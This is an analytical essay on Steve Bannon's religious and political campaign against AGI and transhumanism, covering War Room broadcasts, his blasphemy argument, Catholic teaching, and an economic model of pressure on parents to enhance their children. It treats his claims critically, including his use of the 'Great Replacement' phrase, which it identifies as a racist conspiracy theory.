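# Steve Bannon on AGI and transhumanism as a civilizational and spiritual threat

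## Who Steve Bannon is and how he came to campaign against transhumanism

Steve Bannon (born 1953) is an American political strategist and broadcaster, best known as Donald Trump's former chief strategist. He served in the US Navy, worked at the bank Goldman Sachs and invested in media companies. According to Frontline's *Steve Bannon*, he was executive chairman of the right-wing news site Breitbart News, then advised Trump's 2016 campaign and later became White House chief strategist. He left in August 2017, after seven months. In 2020 he started War Room, a podcast and video stream that backed Trump's claim to have won that year's election. He later served four months in prison for contempt of Congress because he refused to testify about the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

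Bannon makes most of his statements on AI on his show, War Room. *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (Inskeep, 2025) describes it as a two-hour morning stream that he hosts from a studio in his Washington home. The size of its audience is uncertain. In a 2025 interview with The Harvard Salient, a conservative student paper, Bannon said that War Room was "the number two podcast in the nation every day" and had an audience in the millions, although Spotify, YouTube and Facebook had all banned it (*An Interview with Steve Bannon*).

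Bannon has attacked transhumanism on the programme since at least February 2021. His case has since grown, and he now holds that building superhuman minds is blasphemous, that technology will split the human species into the "enhanced" and the rest, and that a few billionaires are pressing ahead without asking anyone.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially every intellectual task. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human bodies and minds, including ageing and death. Its methods include gene editing, brain implants and drugs that slow ageing.

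In The Harvard Salient, Bannon described the "singularity" as a convergence of several industries: AGI, robotics, quantum computing, advanced chip design and CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. He said they are all "accelerating and converging on a spot", and that at that spot "you have enhanced homo sapiens". The term usually means the point at which self-improving AI makes change too fast to predict or control.

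The singularity usually means a change in machines that could leave human bodies as they are, but Bannon's version ends with an altered human being. He therefore treats AGI as one part of transhumanism, which is why he can move from chatbots to brain chips in a single answer. This usage is weak because the technologies need not arrive together. A company could build superintelligence without altering anyone's genes, and parents could buy gene editing for their children in a world without AGI, so a law against either technology would do little about the other.

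### The "Judeo-Christian West" in crisis

Bannon had a theory of Western decline years before he talked about AI. He set it out in June 2014, while he was running Breitbart, in a Skype talk to a conference on poverty held inside the Vatican. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How Steve Bannon Sees the Entire World* gives the transcript. He began with the Sarajevo assassination, on the eve of its centenary. He said that Europe before 1914 was peaceful, prosperous and Christian, and that the war opened a century of barbarity. He argued that the West survived because it had an "enlightened" capitalism, whose leaders were mostly believing Christians and Jews and whose wealth reached a rising middle class.

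He saw three tendencies undoing this. The first was capitalism without its religious foundations, either the state-run cronyism of China and Russia or the libertarian capitalism he associated with the novelist Ayn Rand, which "looks to make people commodities". The second was secularisation, above all among the young, and the third was a war with "jihadist Islamic fascism". He also described a political divide between working people and "the party of Davos", an elite in New York who feel closer to people in London and Berlin than to people in Kansas.

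This history is selective. The countries that went to war in 1914 were the practising Christian ones he was praising. He called the Second World War a fight of the Judeo-Christian West "versus atheists", yet he also named the Soviet Union, an officially atheist state, among the powers that Western industry had equipped to win it. Two religious critics, Antonio Spadaro and Marcelo Figueroa, objected to this whole way of thinking. PBS reported that they had listed Bannon among the exponents of a "dominionist" doctrine, which would submit the state to the Bible and prepares for a final showdown between good and evil.

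Bannon himself has connected this older theme to AI. When The Harvard Salient asked him whether the answer to the technological convergence was political, cultural or religious, he said that people "have lost touch with the underpinnings of the Judeo-Christian West". He had used almost the same words about capitalism in 2014. He predicted that, with that foundation gone, at least a third of the population would accept a chip or a "designer baby" if it helped their golf game or got their children into Harvard. He cited no survey for the figure. He evidently thinks that religious belief would make people refuse, and that too few still hold it firmly.

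Bannon's economic views also connect to his campaign against transhumanism. *Does humanity have a future in the virtual and AI age*, an opinion column in the Indian newspaper DT Next, says he sees an unrestrained Silicon Valley primarily as a variation on the globalism that Trump campaigned against in 2016. That fits the Vatican talk, in which Bannon's complaint about Wall Street was that "people are looked at as commodities".

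### Traditionalism

Bannon has also read widely in an obscure school called Traditionalism. Its basic doctrine, according to The American Conservative's *The Mystical Steve Bannon*, is that all the world's religions teach a version of the same universal truths. The school's founder was the French philosopher René Guénon (1886–1951), who grew up Catholic, studied Hinduism and converted to Islam. He taught that time moves in a cycle of four ages, from gold through silver and bronze to a dark age, after which destruction brings the golden age back. The ages belong to four castes in turn: priests, warriors, merchants and slaves. He therefore saw what moderns call progress as mostly decay. The Italian writer Julius Evola (1898–1974), who collaborated with the Fascists, added a hierarchy of races and sexes.

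The main evidence for Bannon's interest in Traditionalism is *War for Eternity* (2020) by Benjamin Teitelbaum, a scholar of the radical right at the University of Colorado. Teitelbaum had been teaching Traditionalism as a curiosity. His students called it "Dungeons and Dragons for racists", according to CU Boulder's *Inside Steve Bannon's War for Eternity* (2020), and he was astonished when the press reported in 2016 that Bannon, Trump's strategist, was reading Evola. He then interviewed Bannon for about twenty hours. Turner's *Traditionalism redux* dates the interviews to between June 2018 and September 2019.

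Bannon adopted only part of the doctrine. Mark Sedgwick, a historian of the movement, reviewed the book in *Bannon, Traditionalism, Dugin and Olavo* (2020) and quoted Bannon's summary of what he keeps: "the rejection of modernity, the rejection of the Enlightenment, the rejection of materialism". The New Lines Magazine essay *Trump Ally Steve Bannon Wants to Destroy U.S. Society*, which draws on the same interviews, adds that he was always eager to distance himself from Evola's racism and sexism. He also reversed Guénon's social order, which put labourers at the bottom and treated their rule as the mark of the dark age. Bannon sees the American working class as the carriers of tradition and the wealthy elite as enslaved by money.

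It is hard to say how much this influenced his views on AI. The resemblance is obvious, since he soon accused technologists of materialism and a false faith in progress. But a Catholic can object to materialism without having read Guénon, and Teitelbaum's interviews ended more than a year before the first War Room broadcasts on transhumanism. Truthdig's *Machine Learning MAGA* divides Trump's movement into "traditionalists", including Bannon, and "transhumanists", but it uses "traditionalists" for religious conservatives in general, not for followers of Guénon.

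### The broadcasts of February 2021

The main record of the early broadcasts is *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory*, an article by Media Matters, a progressive organisation that monitors conservative media to criticise them. The article is hostile in tone, as its title suggests, but it gives dates and direct quotations, mostly in short fragments.

On 18 February Bannon's guest was Andrew Torba, head of the social network Gab. Torba said that Silicon Valley's elites consider themselves "a superior race" and want to put chips in people's brains and wrists and alter their DNA. He said that whoever controls the chips will control the minds of the people who carry them, and that ordinary people will become "digital serfs". Two days later the pair urged listeners to leave mainstream institutions and build a "Christian-centric economy". When Torba spoke of technology executives who want to live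 forever and "be gods", Bannon replied that such experiments "are going on today".

On 24 February he told viewers they would soon see "how this interconnects" with the creation of the coronavirus in a Wuhan laboratory, and said that "global elitist secularists" wanted to "go beyond humanity". Media Matters noted that the theme fit his anti-vaccine rhetoric and could deepen his audience's fear of the vaccines, which were just then reaching the public. The promised connection to the virus is the weakest part of these broadcasts, because even if the virus did escape from a laboratory, that would be evidence of dangerous research and poor containment, not of a plan to redesign human beings.

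Bannon came closest to a full argument in the broadcast of 26 February. He called transhumanism "a religion of the technocratic elite". Its followers, he said, are atheists and materialists, so they expect nothing after death and look to technology for "eternal life". He said that, unlike other religions, it does not address "the real true consciousness", and that one day it will "be the God that failed", as communism was. The phrase comes from the title of a 1949 book in which former communists and sympathisers explained how they had lost faith in the party. He also said that "the deplorables", meaning Trump's voters, were paying for this research without knowing it. The complaint that ordinary people finance an elite's projects comes from his account of the 2008 bank bailouts, and he would make it again about AI.

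Bannon recommended *Homo Deus*, by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, to his listeners as background. The book is about what people might do with the power to overcome sickness and death. Bannon called it "absolutely brilliant" and said everyone should get it. Media Matters replied that he had misused the book by presenting its visions as a *fait accompli*, when Harari is careful not to predict that they will come true.

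The criticism is fair about immortality, which nobody was close to achieving in 2021, but less fair about the remark on experiments. A Chinese scientist had announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, and Elon Musk's company Neuralink was testing brain implants in animals. Bannon was wrong to group these with speculative ideas, such as compulsory chips and eternal life, and to speak of all of them in the present tense.

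### Joe Allen and *Dark Aeon*

Bannon soon had a specialist on the subject in Joe Allen, War Room's "transhumanism editor". Allen had a master's degree from Boston University, where he studied how cognitive science and human evolution bear on religion, and he earned his living as a rigger, hanging lights and sound equipment for concerts. The pandemic ended that work. CNN's Hadas Gold reports in *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular* that he then traveled and wrote about new technology for conservative outlets such as The Federalist until he landed a place on War Room. Bannon told Gold he knew early on that Allen's message would reach working-class and lower-middle-class Americans, and that he had encouraged Allen to take it on tour.

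Allen's book *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* came out in August 2023 from War Room Books, with a foreword by Bannon. Allen (2023) defines transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine". He writes that the merger now consists of billions of people using smartphones, and that the next stage will be "hardwiring our brains to artificial intelligence systems". The title refers to the Gnostic Gospels, early Christian texts in which an aeon, a divine being named Sophia, falls from grace. Sophia is also the name of a well-known humanoid robot, which Allen treats as the symbol of a new "techno-religion". He does not think everyone behind it is wicked, and he is preoccupied with the paradox of "good people constructing a digital abomination". He also thinks readers can resist, and an appendix offers a 55-point plan to stay human.

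Allen's thesis depends on how he defines transhumanism. Blaze Media's *The cyborg future is coming* quotes a narrower definition from him, in which transhumanism is a "quest" to get "beyond the human" through science and technology. Few phone owners are trying to do that. By counting phones as the first stage of the merger, Allen can say that it is already happening to nearly everyone, which makes his warning more urgent. However, this broader use of the word doesn't distinguish a person who checks the weather on a phone from one who wants a computer in his skull, and it also covers people who watch War Room on their phones. Allen could answer that phones matter because each step makes the next one easier to accept, but that claim about how habits spread needs its own evidence.

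Allen's opponents took him seriously enough to debate him, and the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, in *Philosophy*, advertised the event as a contest with Bannon's "anti-transhumanist attack dog". Allen places himself somewhere in the middle of the right. He told Salon in *Summoning the demon* (2025) that the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones takes the singularity "entirely too seriously", while ordinary conservatives either know nothing about the technology or do not care.

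### From implants to AGI

In 2021, War Room discussed AI as one topic among others, such as chips under the skin and edited genes. Musk's projects helped make AI more prominent on the show because they linked it to implants. He warned that a godlike AI might threaten humanity, and he was developing a brain implant that was supposed to protect people from it. Salvo's *Resist the Technocracy!* describes two broadcasts in which Allen and Bannon attacked him over this and Allen called him a Trojan horse for an army of robots.

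After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people could use a machine that wrote and answered questions. By 2025 Bannon was putting AGI first in his list of converging technologies and talking about employment as much as the body. He told The Harvard Salient that the entry-level office and technical jobs people hold in their twenties would be "gone very shortly". In October 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing it. That December he told Blaze Media, for *Silicon Rebellion*, that AI was the central issue of the time. In May 2026 he and more than sixty other Trump supporters asked the president to have the government vet AI systems before their release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

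The timing suggests that better models drove the change, but politics also favoured it. Few voters have met anyone with a brain chip, but many have a data centre going up nearby or a child who uses a chatbot. Gold cites a Pew survey of June 2026 in which more Americans expected AI to be bad for society than good. "I sound less crazy now," Allen told her before he spoke at a Dallas megachurch that spring. By April he had a new group, Humans First, which War Room promoted in *Episode 5289* (2026), on stopping data centres in Florida. In September he debated the investor Joe Lonsdale in Dallas. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) introduces Allen as "formerly" War Room's transhumanism editor. Allen spoke that night about data centres, AI tutors and billionaires who had never consulted people like him.

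## The religious argument: superhuman machines as blasphemy

Bannon is a Catholic, and his most serious charge against the people building advanced AI is blasphemy. It starts from the teaching in Genesis that God made human beings in his own image, from which Christians derive human dignity. Bannon has made the case in scattered remarks, which fit together as follows:

1. The Holy Spirit lives in human beings and makes them the image of God.
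2. Anyone who builds a superhuman mind, or redesigns human beings, takes over work that belongs to God.
3. Taking over that work is blasphemy against the Holy Spirit, the one sin that Jesus calls unforgivable.
4. The project is therefore wrong in itself, whatever diseases it cures or wealth it creates.

This conclusion differs from most objections to AI. People who fear that AI will destroy jobs or escape control could drop their objection if someone solved those problems, but no safety test or welfare programme could answer a charge of blasphemy.

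### The broadcast and the interview

An early version of the argument comes from the War Room broadcast of 16 April 2022. It was Holy Saturday, when Christians remember Christ's descent to the dead, and the host asked whether AI was a portal to a "new descent into hell". The broadcast also cited the Gospel of Mark on the unforgivable sin. The transcript was produced by speech-recognition software and doesn't identify speakers, so it cannot prove that a given line is Bannon's. Joe Allen told Salon in 2025 that Bannon had called transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit, and that "he means it in a much more literal sense than I would". This confirms that Bannon made the charge, but Allen gave no date, so his account doesn't confirm the wording of the 2022 broadcast.

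The other main source is Bannon's December 2025 interview with Jon Stokes, a technology writer who also runs engineering at an AI company. "We are summoning the demon," Bannon told him, "in a very primal way." Blaze Media quotes him as then saying that the Holy Spirit is "imbued in us" and makes us in God's image and likeness, "and now this is man doing it". Stokes wrote in summary that Bannon regards AI as part of a transhumanist project that is "quite literally blasphemous". The phrase is Stokes's, but it fits what Allen reported.

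The demon phrase came from Elon Musk, who said in 2014 that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He went on to joke about the man in horror stories who has a pentagram and holy water and feels sure he can control the demon. Repeating the phrase helps Bannon because it shows that one of the builders he attacks has admitted the danger. But Musk was talking about control, and his remark does not support the claim that the work offends God.

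### What the verse is about

The unforgivable sin appears in Mark 3:28–30. The broadcast gives the chapter as 13, in which Jesus foretells the destruction of the Temple and the end of the age. Either the speaker or the software may have made the mistake.

In Mark 3, scribes from Jerusalem accuse Jesus of driving out demons by the power of the prince of demons. He answers that God will forgive every sin and blasphemy except blasphemy against the Holy Spirit. According to the last verse of the passage, he warns them because they had said he had an unclean spirit. They had seen the Spirit do good and called it the devil's work. The passage has nothing to do with technology or with making anything. The Catholic catechism describes the sin as a deliberate refusal to repent and accept God's mercy, which is unforgivable because the sinner rejects forgiveness. On that reading, an AI engineer who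 repents can be forgiven like any other repentant sinner.

Bannon could defend the use of the verse by analogy. The scribes despised the Spirit's work, and a transhumanist who sees a human being as outdated hardware arguably does something similar. But many AI researchers admire the human mind and are trying to copy it. The analogy can also hurt Bannon's own side, because the scribes' mistake was to call a good thing demonic, and a broadcaster who calls AI demonic risks repeating it. Many clergy apparently disagree with him about AI. Truthdig cites a survey in which 77 percent of pastors agreed that "God can work through AI", although only 12 percent were comfortable using it to write sermons.

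Rachel Bovard, a conservative policy strategist who shares Bannon's hostility to transhumanism, used a better text in her speech to the 2025 National Conservatism Conference. She quoted the serpent in Genesis, who promises Eve that she will not die and that she and Adam will "be as gods". That story is at least about people who want to escape death and take a place that is not theirs. If Bannon relied on it, he would have to give up the word "unforgivable", since Christians believe that God forgives the sin of Adam and Eve, but he could still conclude that the project is wrong in itself.

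### Catholic teaching on making minds

The Catholic Church's extensive writing on AI supports Bannon only in part. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note that Pope Francis approved, starts from the same premise as Bannon, that human intelligence is part of the image of God, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about technology. It says that human skill comes from God, that technological progress is part of his plan, and that people who use their skill well take part in the "collaboration of man and woman with God in perfecting the visible creation". For a Catholic, then, making powerful new things cannot in itself be a trespass, and Bannon needs a way to distinguish work that cooperates with God from work that competes with him.

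He would draw the line at making minds. But the Vatican denies that AI is a mind. It holds that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that even a future AGI that appeared truly intelligent would "remain functional", meaning it would produce the outputs of intelligence without the understanding that belongs to a living person with a body and a soul. If that is right, the engineers have not taken over God's work, because they have not made what only God can make.

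The Vatican does warn of the sin of idolatry. It worries that people who have lost touch with God will turn to AI for meaning, and that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak. It adds that these people would really be worshipping humanity itself. This warning concerns how people treat the machine, whereas Bannon objects to building it at all. Suppose a company builds a superhuman system to design medicines and nobody prays to it. The Vatican's warning about idols would not apply, but by Bannon's argument the company would still have done wrong.

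Bannon could fairly reply that an attempt can be sinful even when it is bound to fail, as with the Tower of Babel, whose builders never reached heaven. But this makes the offence depend on what AI's builders are trying to do, and many of them would say they are trying to make a useful product. The reply also gives him less reason for alarm. If the machine cannot be a rival mind, the remaining fear is what it does, and the Vatican is calmer about that than he is. It says that the risk to humanity's survival "demands serious attention" but that misuse by malicious people is the more immediate concern.

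Church theologians are much closer to Bannon on transhumanism. The International Theological Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), published with Pope Leo XIV's approval, calls the quest for immortality through technology a presumption "both naive and arrogant". It warns against the dream of an evolutionary leap in which people invent themselves "almost in the manner of self-generation". *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God* (Mares, 2026) also reports the document's warning that people who put total trust in a world ruled by machines risk exchanging the living God for a "virtual God".

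The commission accepts the desire for something beyond ordinary human life, which Christians share, but objects that transhumanists try to manufacture what a person can only receive as a gift. The document's conclusion is about "divinisation", the doctrine that God raises people to share in his own life. This is a more careful form of Bannon's remark that "now this is man doing it". Unlike his version, it explains why hoping for eternal life from God is holy while seeking it through technology is arrogant, though it only persuades people who believe that God offers such a gift.

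### Ordinary AI

Bannon's argument is about superhuman minds and altered human beings, so it gives no reason to object to software that reads X-rays or translates a letter. Yet he told Stokes that "artificial intelligence", without qualification, was the central issue of the time, and he described the industry's current work as summoning a demon. He can connect this broader objection to his argument by saying that today's chatbots are steps toward superintelligence, since the same companies build both. That is a reason to object to the companies' goal, but not to blame a nurse who uses a chatbot to draft a report.

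Bovard drew this line more clearly. She accepts AI as a tool that helps people with their natural activities but rejects it as a substitute for human knowledge, relationships or craft. She told the conference that transhumanism was "an existential threat to human dignity straight from the pathetic boardrooms of hell" and compared enhancement to eugenics and child sacrifice, "this time with VC backing". "Human dignity is not a problem to be solved," she said. In the same speech she said that conservatives "should not cower in a Luddite crouch". She supported AI in healthcare, transport and data analysis and wanted the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries.

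Her position is easier to accept than Bannon's, but the general-purpose system that helps a doctor with a diagnosis can also replace the doctor, and a more capable system is better at both. A country that races to stay ahead in AI may therefore build what she condemns. Bannon's demand that the whole enterprise stop is at least consistent on this point.

### Healing and enhancement

The argument against remaking human beings has to allow for medicine. Christians have run hospitals for centuries, and the commission says we must not resign ourselves to every limitation and fragility of life. So there must be a point where healing becomes redesign, and Bannon has not said where it is.

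The same device can treat one person and enhance another. A brain implant that lets a paralysed man move a cursor restores something he has lost, but it might let a healthy man type faster than anyone alive. A drug for dementia might sharpen a student's memory. One could define medicine by its aim of restoring normal health. That works for the paralysed man but badly for ageing, because normal health at ninety includes decline, and every successful treatment for heart disease lengthens life. The commission's condemnation is easier to apply because it targets the pursuit of immortality, which few heart patients seek, but it gives little guidance on a gene edit that adds ten years.

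The commission writes that human dignity is a free gift that nobody has constructed or acquired. If people did not make the image of God, it is hard to see how they could engineer it away. On this view, a child whose parents edited her genes would bear it as fully as any other child. Bannon can therefore accuse the parents or the scientists of presumption, but this teaching gives him no basis for treating the child as less than human. He would need a different argument to show that enhancement destroys what the Spirit gave.

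### The four horsemen and eternal life

In June 2025 Bannon turned to the motives of the people building AI. On War Room he spoke of "the four horsemen of the apocalypse", who bring conquest, war, famine and death in the Book of Revelation. The passage that Salon quotes names three: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Musk, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Bannon said that AI would be the most radical transformation in all human history and that "the most irresponsible people" were in charge of it. He said they wanted money and power, but he put first "their own efforts for eternal life", which he attributed to their not believing in the Judeo-Christian West, and he said, "It must be stopped."

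Allen told Salon that he did not think Bannon meant the horsemen literally. Bannon does mean the remark about eternal life seriously, and it repeats what he said in 2021 about the "religion of the technocratic elite". Whether AI executives want to live forever is a factual question, and the answer varies from one to another. Even if they all did, that would not prove that the technology is blasphemous. A devout Christian might build the same system to cure her daughter's cancer, and if making a superhuman mind is wrong in itself, she would be as guilty as Altman. Attacking the executives' motives helps Bannon mainly by giving his listeners people to blame.

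Salon also suggested that AI might be part of Bannon's struggle with Musk for influence over Trump, and noted that Bannon had called for the government to nationalise Musk's company SpaceX. The religious argument appeared on War Room years before Musk joined Trump's circle, so the rivalry can't be its source, though it may well explain some of Bannon's vehemence.

### Demons and ghost stories

Bannon uses the language of demons freely. Armstrong's *Steve Bannon is using right-wing religious rhetoric about “spiritual warfare”*, a critical compilation for Media Matters, lists examples from 2021 on. Bannon called a fight over the debt ceiling, the Canadian truckers' protest and the contest for Speaker of the House each a "spiritual war". He called Michigan's attorney general "a demon" and the media owner Rupert Murdoch "the demon father of all this". Because he talks this way even about budget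 votes, a listener learns very little about AI when he calls it a demon. The claim about the Holy Spirit deserves more attention because it is specific enough for others to examine.

His prophecy has a similar weakness. Truthdig quotes him as saying on War Room that "the Antichrist is actually being built today in these research labs". The essay notes that Christians have read new technology into end-times prophecy before. In 1971 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, said that Ezekiel's fire and brimstone must mean nuclear weapons. The investor Peter Thiel, who also calls himself a Christian, identifies the Antichrist with a world government and fears that people alarmed about AI will create one. Bannon therefore invokes the Antichrist to argue for stopping the laboratories, while Thiel does so to argue against regulating them from above. Scripture mentions neither AI laboratories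 nor a world government as the Antichrist, so the prophecy cannot settle their dispute.

Stokes objected as a fellow Christian who accepts that supernatural evil is real. He doubts that superintelligence is coming, and to him the talk of summoning demons is like boys round a campfire frightening each other with made-up ghost stories. This answers the mood of Bannon's broadcasts well, but as a reply to the argument it depends heavily on the doubt about superintelligence, which has become harder to maintain as AI has improved. It also doesn't address the charge of presumption, since people can sin by trying to build superintelligence even if Stokes is right that they will never succeed.

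Stokes grants that present-day models can be demonic in a sense. Bovard had told him that materialists "never understand the portals that you could be opening", an idea close to the host's question on Holy Saturday 2022. Stokes gives a more mundane explanation. Training imposes order on random numbers, he says, but some disordered regions remain, where a user may meet grotesque images or text that feeds depression and delusions of grandeur. The models also learned from human writing, which includes a lot of evil. All of this can happen without a spirit, and engineers can reduce it with better training. It is a reason to be careful with chatbots, but it isn't evidence that they open portals.

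### People who do not share the faith

Bannon's full argument can convince only Christians who accept his reading of Mark. A Jew can agree that God made human beings in his image without accepting Christian doctrine about the Holy Spirit. Allen told Salon that many traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims feel "enormous apprehension" about AI, so there is a religious audience beyond Bannon's own church, but apprehension is much weaker than a belief that the work is blasphemous. The Pew survey that Salon cites is even weaker evidence that people share that belief. It found that 58 percent of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent that it would go too far. People can want more regulation for reasons unrelated to religion, such as fraud or job losses.

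Bannon did offer Stokes a reason that an atheist could accept. "Once you're down this path, it can't be reversed," he said. A society should be slow to do something that may be permanent, whether or not it is blasphemous. But this argument depends on consequences, so it would lose its force if the change proved to be good or if someone found a way to undo it.

He also told Stokes that the basic question was "Who decides what direction we go?", the "tech bros" or the American people. This is hard to reconcile with the religious argument, because if building a superhuman mind is blasphemy, a majority vote could not make it right. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Bannon had signed two months earlier, calls for a prohibition only until there is broad scientific agreement that the work can be done safely and strong public support for it. Once those conditions were met, the statement would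 allow what he says God forbids. He may have signed because a temporary ban was the best he could get.

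## The civilizational argument: a divided species and the people who would divide it

Bannon's second argument does not depend on God. He expects technology to split humanity in two, and he thinks a small group of rich men is bringing this about for its own benefit. In his 2025 interview with The Harvard Salient, he predicted that the converging technologies of his "singularity" would produce an "enhanced" Homo sapiens, and he said that within five or ten years parents would have to decide which kind of human their children should be.

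He did not explain how the technologies would combine, though some of them do help each other. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced funding for a laboratory that develops brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass signals between a brain and a machine. OpenAI expects AI to speed up the laboratory's bioengineering and interpret noisy brain signals. Two items on Bannon's list do converge here, but quantum computing and robots play no obvious part.

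Bannon's talk of a divided species is also imprecise. Biologists usually define a species as a group whose members can breed with one another. Children would not inherit a brain implant, and although they would inherit edited genes, a few edits would not stop them from having children with unedited people. He is describing a class system in which the upper class has better bodies and minds.

### The parents' dilemma

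The most original part of the argument concerns parents who object to enhancement. Bannon imagined a Catholic, Muslim or Jewish parent who does not believe in it but thinks "my kid is not going to have opportunities". Once 10 percent of people had enhanced themselves or their children, he said, the share would quickly reach 30 percent.

A small example shows how the pressure could work. Suppose two equally able children compete for one university place, which is worth $100,000 to either family. An enhancement costs $20,000, and an enhanced child always beats an unenhanced one. If both children have it, or neither does, each has an even chance. On average, a family can expect the following:

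| | Other child not enhanced | Other child enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| **Own child not enhanced** | $50,000 | $0 |
| **Own child enhanced** | $80,000 | $30,000 |

Each family is $30,000 better off if it buys the enhancement, whatever the other family does. But if both buy it, each can expect $30,000 instead of $50,000, because the children have the same even chance as before and each family has spent $20,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

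The example does not yet explain why a religious parent would give in. Suppose a Catholic mother thinks enhancement is wrong and would pay $40,000 to avoid it. Its full cost to her is then $60,000, but the better odds are worth only $50,000 whether or not the other child is enhanced, so she refuses either way. Her child may lose the place, but the other family's purchase gives her no reason to change her mind.

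Bannon's prediction holds only if the pressure to buy grows as more families buy, which happens when most children would normally succeed. Suppose ten children compete for nine jobs, each worth $100,000. If none of the others is enhanced, enhancement raises a child's chance of a job from 90 to 100 percent, which is worth $10,000. If all nine others are enhanced, it raises the chance from zero to 90 percent, which is worth $90,000. In this case, the same mother refuses when no other child is enhanced but gives in when all the others are.

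However, the pressure builds late. When three of the other nine children are enhanced, the enhancement is still worth only about $14,000, less than its price. Competition for scarcer places would therefore have to start the trend, and the example doesn't produce a quick jump from 10 to 30 percent. The example also suggests that religious families have less to fear from competition for Harvard, which Bannon mentioned, than from competition for ordinary jobs.

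All this assumes that the enhancement improves only a child's rank. If it also prevented disease, parents would gain from it even when everyone had it. The argument also assumes that most families can afford the enhancement. If only the rich could, humanity might divide as Bannon fears, but most parents would never face the dilemma. If everyone could afford it and gave in to the pressure, there would be no division. His two predictions can both come true only if a large group refuses enhancement on grounds of conscience or can't afford it.

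Families might also refuse to compete. In a column carried by DT Next, Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who interviewed Bannon in January 2025, wrote that attempts to wall off older ways of life usually end in stagnation, but that complete separation can work, as it does for the Amish. A Catholic community with its own schools and employers could refuse enhancement together. Andrew Torba's "Christian-centric economy", which War Room promoted in 2021, would serve this purpose, though few Americans would want to live as separately as the Amish.

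A law is the more practical remedy. In the university example, a ban would leave each family with $50,000 instead of $30,000, so even parents who want to buy would have reason to vote for it. Bannon accepts this and told the Salient that "you're going to need some regulatory apparatus". A ban would be hard to enforce against parents who travel abroad and would need an exception for medicine.

Another difficulty is Bannon's own forecast that machines will soon take entry-level jobs. If they do, parents will gain less by paying to put their child ahead of others.

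### Implants and embryos in 2026

In 2026 no parent can buy a brain implant that makes a healthy child cleverer. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. The patient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016 and used a computer with a stick in his mouth. *The Merge*, Vance's profile for LIFE magazine, describes how a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of Arbaugh's brain that controls movement. The electrodes pick up his brain signals so that he can move a cursor by thinking.

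Neuralink has since worked with more than thirty participants. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental and does not restore movement or natural speech. For now it helps people do with difficulty what others can do with a finger, so the parents of a healthy child have no reason to want one. Bannon can reply that Musk has always called patients the first step. Arbaugh himself, according to Vance, loved the idea of becoming a cyborg.

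Embryo selection is closer to what Bannon fears, because healthy people can already pay for it. A laboratory reads the DNA of a couple's IVF embryos, and the couple chooses one partly by its predicted traits. By 2025 American companies were selling predictions of intelligence as well as disease risk. But selection cannot add a gene that neither parent carries, and the predictions are weak. In 2019 the geneticists Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average. Companies have since advertised larger gains. Even if the gain were several times that size, many unselected children would still score higher than selected ones, whereas the example assumed that an enhanced child always wins. Parents who believe the advertising may still feel the pressure.

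### Oligarchs and "technofeudalism"

Bannon's view of who is responsible comes from his populism. In the interview with Douthat, he objected to placing the investor Marc Andreessen on the right. Raw Story's *'Disgusting and revolting'* quotes him as saying that Andreessen and the other "oligarchs" were progressives who converted on election night in 2024, when Trump won Pennsylvania. He was wrong about Andreessen and Musk, the two men he attacks most on this subject, who had both endorsed Trump that July. He then said that the oligarchs "believe in technofeudalism" and were "taking us back a millennium".

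The Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis, a left-wing former finance minister, popularized the word "technofeudalism." Livingston's *Bannon Talks Techno-Feudalism* explains Varoufakis's theory that companies such as Amazon and Meta own platforms that work like a lord's estate, and that their income is rent because users produce valuable data for them without pay every time they click. Bannon shares the hostility to monopoly, and told the Salient that Google, Facebook, Amazon and Twitter had no competitors because the Justice Department had let them become monopolies. His description fits online search better than AI, where several companies are competing hard.

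He adds that ordinary people are paying for it all. He told the Salient that the oligarchs wanted a "$500 billion bailout", justified by the race with China, and that someone earning $35,000 a year would have to underwrite it. Later in the same interview he put the sum at $500 million. The larger figure matches Stargate, a data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025, but they said private investors would fund it. His case would be stronger if he pointed to the tax exemptions that many states give data centres.

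He also complains that citizens have no say. "We have no controls over this," he told Douthat, speaking of AI. That is an exaggeration, and it is false of the brain chips he mentions alongside it, because Neuralink needed the FDA's permission to test them on people. But the FDA judges whether a device is safe and effective for patients. No public body has asked Americans whether they want a society in which healthy people buy such devices, and Bannon is right that this is a political question.

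### The "Great Replacement" of Homo sapiens

Bannon has also presented the division of the species as a plot to replace it. "The Great Replacement theory is homo sapiens," he told a live audience, in remarks that Media Matters transcribed. "That's what they're trying to replace." He said "they" wanted to be immortal, thought the planet had too many people, and would hide the project behind the name of the Cancer Moonshot, a government cancer research programme.

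The Great Replacement, named by the French writer Renaud Camus in 2011, is a racist conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with non-white immigrants. Many believers say that Jews direct the plan. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used the phrase as the title of his manifesto, and the man who murdered ten Black people in Buffalo in 2022 held the same belief. Migration does change populations, but there is no evidence of such a plot.

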